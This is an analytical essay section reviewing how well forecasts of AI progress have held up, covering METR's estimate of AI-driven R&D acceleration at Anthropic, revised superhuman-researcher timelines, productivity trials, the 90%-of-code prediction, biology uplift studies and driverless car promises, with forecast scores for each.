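
### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply earlier because of one piece of evidence, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

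METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
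|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% range | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The pace has risen by 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as without it.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing,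 but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

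#### From faster progress to faster researchers

If growth in computing power stays the same, doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires researchers to improve their methods more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that a model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add together. Suppose methods contribute 2 units of growth a year and computing power contributes 1. To double the total from 3 to 6 while computing power still contributes 1, methods must contribute 5, which is 2.5 times as much as before. If the two had started out equal, methods would have to improve three times as fast.

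Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the simple form

Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

then improving methods two to three times as fast without extra computing power requires four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra raised her rough estimate to ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. She stresses that this is very uncertain, and the square in her calculation makes it sensitive to the first number. If AI were making methods improve only 1.3 times as fast, the same formula would require a speed-up of just 1.7.

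#### A rival explanation

The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that AI assistance may not be the cause. The index also sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the leading models should now be improving at about four times the original rate, and they are not. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI.

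This explanation fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined. METR says the gap between this figure and Anthropic's could also have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration at first. Its argument that AI is the main cause today depends on evidence outsiders cannot see, so there is better support for the claim that Anthropic's progress sped up than for the claim that AI is the main cause.

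### The forecasts of 10 November

Five days after METR's study, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast had been the earliest in the group, with a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. In the new forecasts, every member thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

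Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the forecasters' own model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. If METR's central figures are right, the model failed to anticipate this, and a forecast of 4% gets a Brier score of 0.92 and a logarithmic score of −3.2, almost as bad as the superforecasters' result on the mathematics olympiad. If progress is actually 1.3 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI's effect is only 1.24-fold, and the model did not fail on this question.

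The group tried to find out what had gone wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. It did not discard the model. Instead it kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and compared the result with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
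| Uplift gained for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of these methods rely on METR's estimates or Anthropic's own data, and a mistake in either would shift several dates at once. The earliest date moves later when the group requires the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's influence then grows less steeply than in a typical simulation that matches only the November figure.

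Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up in 2026, having expected only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He says the laboratories had been describing this for some time, and that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. He concedes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but the unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

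In February, the speed-up of research was the scenario's worst score, at 17% of the forecast pace. By November it was five months ahead of the forecast. Part of that change came from better access to evidence, so the February figure may have been too low.

Since August, the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If laboratories slow down and the milestone does not arrive in 2027, nobody will be able to show that the forecasts were wrong.

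### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic made a bolder forecast than any of these in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a person does, work alone for days or weeks, and operate laboratory equipment.

In November 2025 Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance of happening on time. He had sketched a path from current models to Anthropic's date and found that the time horizon would need to double in less than a month, while he expected each doubling to take about 5.5 months. Earlier in the year, he had written that fully automating AI research before 2028 would most likely require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

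Anthropic's deadline has not quite passed, but on the full definition its date looks somewhat too early. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which most Nobel-level scientists could not expect to do, and agents can work alone on large programs. But METR's researchers found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, and even Lifland and colleagues expected AI to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 rather than 2026.

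Greenblatt's Brier score will be 0.004 if the deadline passes without powerful AI and 0.88 if powerful AI arrives in time. Anthropic gave no probability, but if "expect" is read as 70%, its score would be 0.49 if the deadline passes without powerful AI and 0.09 if it arrives in time.

A forecast that is a year too early can still be more useful than one that is twenty years too late. Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts had been too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen within six months tends to happen in six to eighteen months.

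### Sceptics' predictions and bets

Sceptics of rapid AI progress have made fewer dated forecasts than enthusiasts, but some have bet on theirs. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 at even odds that no AI would earn an A on five of six of his exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one. GPT-4 earned an A about two months later, and Caplan accepted that he would probably lose. Accepting even odds implies that he gave AI at most a 50% chance, so if he loses, his Brier score will be 0.25 or worse.

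Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has done better over short periods. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it wouldn't be, and Musk did not accept. If "probably" means 60%, Musk's Brier score is 0.36, compared with 0.0025 for someone who gave his prediction a 5% chance (lower is better).

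Marcus also correctly predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in 2025. In March 2024, he predicted that by the end of that year there would be several models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no massive advance and no reliable way to stop models from inventing facts. The first two happened, and models still invent facts. Whether there was a massive advance depends on how much weight a grader gives to o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

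These successes should be judged against the same baseline as everyone else's. Over a single year, a person who always predicts that no revolution will occur is nearly always right and can learn little from it. The approach fails badly on the occasions that matter most. For example, Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of a breakthrough in mathematics, which came true fourteen months later. A forecaster who had given that outcome a 2% chance would have a logarithmic score of −3.9, a penalty as large as the combined penalty for nearly 200 correct forecasts made with 98% confidence.

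A bet that Marcus made in late 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is a longer test. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Brundage pays $20,000 to a charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning (10 in 11) to break even on average. The bet reveals much less about Marcus's views, because anyone who put Brundage's chances below 91% should have been happy to take Marcus's side.

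Some of the tasks look close to being achieved, including turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, learning a new video game within hours, and writing more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs. Three others are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage can win only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so AI has to manage at least one of those three. The judges will have to decide whether a famous mathematical proof counts as the discovery.

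## Forecasts of what AI would do outside the tests

Forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI on tests. Their record on its practical effects is more mixed. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025, for instance, expected too little revenue and too much public concern. When a practical forecast comes true late or not at all, there are three common causes:

- Late ability: AI still can't do the task by the forecast date.
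- Slow adoption: AI can do the task, but cost, regulation or habit keeps people from using it.
- Loose measure: the forecast has several reasonable readings, and the verdict depends on which one the grader picks.

A forecaster who overestimated what AI models could do should expect less of the next ones. If the models were as capable as predicted but people adopted them more slowly, the forecaster can keep the same view of the models and expect their effects to come later.

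### Would AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the procedure:

1. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in large open-source projects they already worked on.
2. They forecast how long each task would take them with AI and without it.
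3. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developers did the work, usually recorded their screens, and reported their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

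METR also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to forecast the result. It described the design to them in detail and offered up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The payment shrank with the square of the error.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 times |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 times |
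| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32 times |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25 times |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84 times |

All three groups predicted that AI would save time, but the work took longer with it. The uncertainty range for the increase was 2% to 39%, so even the low end was far from the forecasts. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), but they misjudged the effect of AI both beforehand and after weeks of using the tools.

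The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Many also said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years on the project.

The best explanation seems to be that the models became able to do the work later than forecast. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. Some of that work would get full marks on a benchmark that only runs the code, but a project's reviewers would send it back.

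The trial covered a small and unusual group, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Developers starting a new project, or working on code they don't know, may have gained a lot from the same tools. But the experts knew which kind of developer they were forecasting for, so the choice of group does not excuse their forecasts.

### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. It cut the new developers' time by 4%, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect.

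METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 60, a saving of 40%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the total for the six tasks left in the trial falls from 60 hours to 52, a saving of only 13%.

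METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred some people. Some developers abandoned tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, so they could not say how many hours a single task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless describes the speed-up from recent models as material, and says this kind of trial will be unreliable from now on. Most of the later evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% boost in productivity, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic expects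 the true figure to be somewhat lower.

The 2025 trial gives a way to correct such estimates. Its developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 reduces the late-2025 estimate to no speedup and the March estimate to a speedup of about 2.7 times. The correction is crude, since Anthropic's staff use AI far more than those developers did and may judge its effect more or less accurately. But even the corrected March figure is well above the 1.6 that experts had forecast for early 2025, so their forecast may have been about a year too early for people who use AI heavily.

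When individuals work faster, their organisation doesn't speed up by the same amount. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November estimate of a doubled pace was higher, but still well below the staff's estimate that their own output had quadrupled.

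A related forecast is still open. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would reach three times its 2018–2024 pace, averaged over some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The last period that counts is 2027 and 2028, so a burst of progress starting late in 2028 would have to be enormous to raise the two-year average enough. METR and the institute envisaged having a panel of experts compare the models, so the result would depend a good deal on judgement.

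### Would AI write 90% of the code?

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The transcript in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) shows that he still expected programmers to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether it was secure. The 90% forecast had a deadline of 10 September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant or what counted as code.

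#### The narrow reading: Anthropic's own code

The most charitable reading of Amodei's forecast applies it only to Anthropic. Redwood Research assessed it on that basis in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, seven months after he made it. From public statements and private conversations, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) on a minority of teams, but only around 50% across the company. Amodei had recently called his prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly.

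AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. With a starting share of 3%, the pace ratio is (50 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 0.54. Redwood suggests reading "three to six months" as a 65% chance within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the score from always answering 50%.

Redwood expected the share to reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after the forecast, or by June 2026 at the latest. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's share of merged code was more than 80%. The company calls this figure conservative because it can't trace the origin of every line and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The narrow forecast was therefore too early by at least several months, but probably by less than a year and a half.

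The prediction looks more accurate if scripts and experimental code also count. With those included, Anthropic's leaders put AI's share of code at 90% or more, and Redwood thought the share might already have been closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025. In January, Fortune (2026) judged the prediction largely true of Anthropic itself.

#### The broad reading: everyone's code

Most people who heard the prediction probably took it to mean programmers in general, and on that reading it was wrong by a wide margin. Google was one of the heaviest users of AI, yet AI generated only about half of its new code in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). That was up from 25% in 2024, and the share reached 75% by April 2026. In odds, those three shares are 1 to 3, 1 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the odds tripled in about a year and again in about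 six months. Another tripling gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If it also took six months, Google reached Amodei's figure around October 2026, roughly a year after his deadline.

Other companies are further behind. JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, they said agents had fully written about 47% of their code in the previous month (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). Only 22% put the figure above 80%. The averages for the survey's three categories of code add up to 112% because respondents chose from broad bands. Scaling them to 100% lowers the agents' share to about 42%.

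The average share of code that developers produce with AI also differs from AI's share of all code. Suppose one developer produces 10,000 lines, with AI writing 90% of them, and another produces 1,000 lines, with AI writing 10%. Their average share is 50%, but AI wrote 83% of the lines. If heavy users of agents produce much more code than others, AI's share of the world's new code could be well above 47%.

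EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) warns against averaging the published figures for similar reasons, and notes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share. One survey it cites asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted", a looser standard than JetBrains used. Respondents, all of whom used AI at work, put the share at 42% for 2025 and expected 55% for 2026. By the autumn of 2026, then, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and about half elsewhere, though the second figure is very uncertain.

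Slow adoption explains much of why the forecast was wrong outside Anthropic, since other developers could buy nearly the same tools that Anthropic's engineers used. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, about twice the share in Europe. Differences in model capabilities are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

#### What a share of code measures

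Even a correct forecast of this kind is a poor guide to productivity. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI does 90% of that writing without using any of the engineer's time, the engineer saves 36% of the week and works about 1.6 times as fast. Time spent checking the AI's code reduces that gain. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that reviewing code has become a bottleneck.

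Critics and defenders of the forecast disagree over whether it was about lines of code. In *Dario Amodei*, an online discussion of the prediction, one grader marked it false, arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure because a short script can generate a huge number of them. Another participant replied that lines are a bad measure of productivity but a natural measure of the amount of code. The second view is fairer to what Amodei said, although his critics are right that many listeners took it as a claim about replacing programmers.

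*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a later figure, from September, that is closer to what those listeners cared about. Judged by that 26 percent, a forecaster who had equated writing 90% of the code with doing 90% of the work would have been far too optimistic.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had followed roughly the path he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wasn't sure he would have predicted how far ahead programming would be. That margin is small for a forecast made a decade ahead but large for one that covers six months.

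### Forecasts about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected two sets of forecasts about AI and biology, and they erred in opposite directions. For the first, it surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median respondent expected no AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

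By April 2025, within months of the survey, OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team, so the forecast was at least five years too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that models had probably passed another of the study's thresholds, although most experts had expected the capabilities on its list to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute ran the comparison with virologists only after seeing the forecasts, so respondents could not use its result.

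This error resembles the ones on MATH and FrontierMath, and the question was of the same kind, since it concerned answers to a test. The institute's other study asked about practical work. A non-profit organisation, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned some to use the internet alone and others to use AI models as well. Before the results were known, 77 people forecast the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

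| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. If the groups were equal in size, about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. It is much less likely to have missed a benefit as large as the median forecast, under which about 20 people in the AI group would have succeeded.

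Forecasters overestimated how far a model's knowledge would help someone with no laboratory experience. The question was about models that already existed, so timing can't explain the error. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off. They also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, which suggests that they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The superforecasters came closest, helped by their caution about large effects. That caution had hurt them on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, where they were further off than the domain experts. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

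After seeing the result, most forecasters lowered their expectations for the AI group in later trials. Their new median forecasts were 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those figures imply very slow improvement and may be an overreaction to one trial of models from mid-2025.

### Driverless cars

Companies have been promising driverless cars by particular dates for longer than large language models have existed. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were likewise too early about a physical task, folding laundry. The promises made since 2018 include these:

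| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors will put cars without steering wheels or pedals into a taxi service in 2019 | January 2018 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and lost its funding in December 2024 |
| Waymo will open a driverless service to the public in 2018 | Early 2018 | It launched in December 2018, mostly with safety drivers, and opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020 |
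| Waymo will add up to 20,000 cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | March 2018 | It gave about 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 |
| Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | April 2019 | It launched a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

All four forecasts were too early, by between two years and more than five. Waymo forecast a million trips a day for 2022. Its 400,000 weekly rides come to about 57,000 a day, or 6% of that. Weekly rides had grown from 100,000 in August 2024, doubling about every nine months. At that rate Waymo would reach a million a day in early 2029, about seven years late.

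By February 2026 Waymo was running driverless taxis in six American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had reached about 250,000 driverless rides a week by late 2025. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in July 2025 that the company's taxi service would probably reach half of the American population by the end of that year. Tesla began to give some rides in Austin without an employee in the car in January 2026.

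All three causes of error appear in this record. Tesla's forecast of a million robotaxis failed because the software wasn't ready. It still needed a person watching the road in 2020 and for years afterwards. Waymo could carry passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix by 2020, so its later delays owe more to slow adoption. It had to test in each new city, obtain permits, and buy and maintain the cars. The two causes overlap, because a system that works in sunny suburbs may not yet handle snow or a crowded city centre.

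Waymo opened a paid ride service in December 2018, meeting its promise to launch that year, but most rides had a person behind the wheel. Because the measure was loose, the verdict on the forecast depends on whether a grader checks the launch date or whether the cars were driverless.

Driving also requires far more reliability than most AI tests do. METR's headline time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and a model that solves 99.9% of a benchmark has saturated it. If 0.1% of Waymo's rides went seriously wrong, it would have 400 serious failures a week. One accident can undo years of progress. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. Forecasts that extend a trend in a product's use therefore have to allow for such setbacks, which don't occur in benchmark records.

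After so many missed dates, forecasters could now be too cautious. In 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. If the total number of trips stays the same, driverless trips would have to double about every twelve months, which is slower than Waymo's recent growth.
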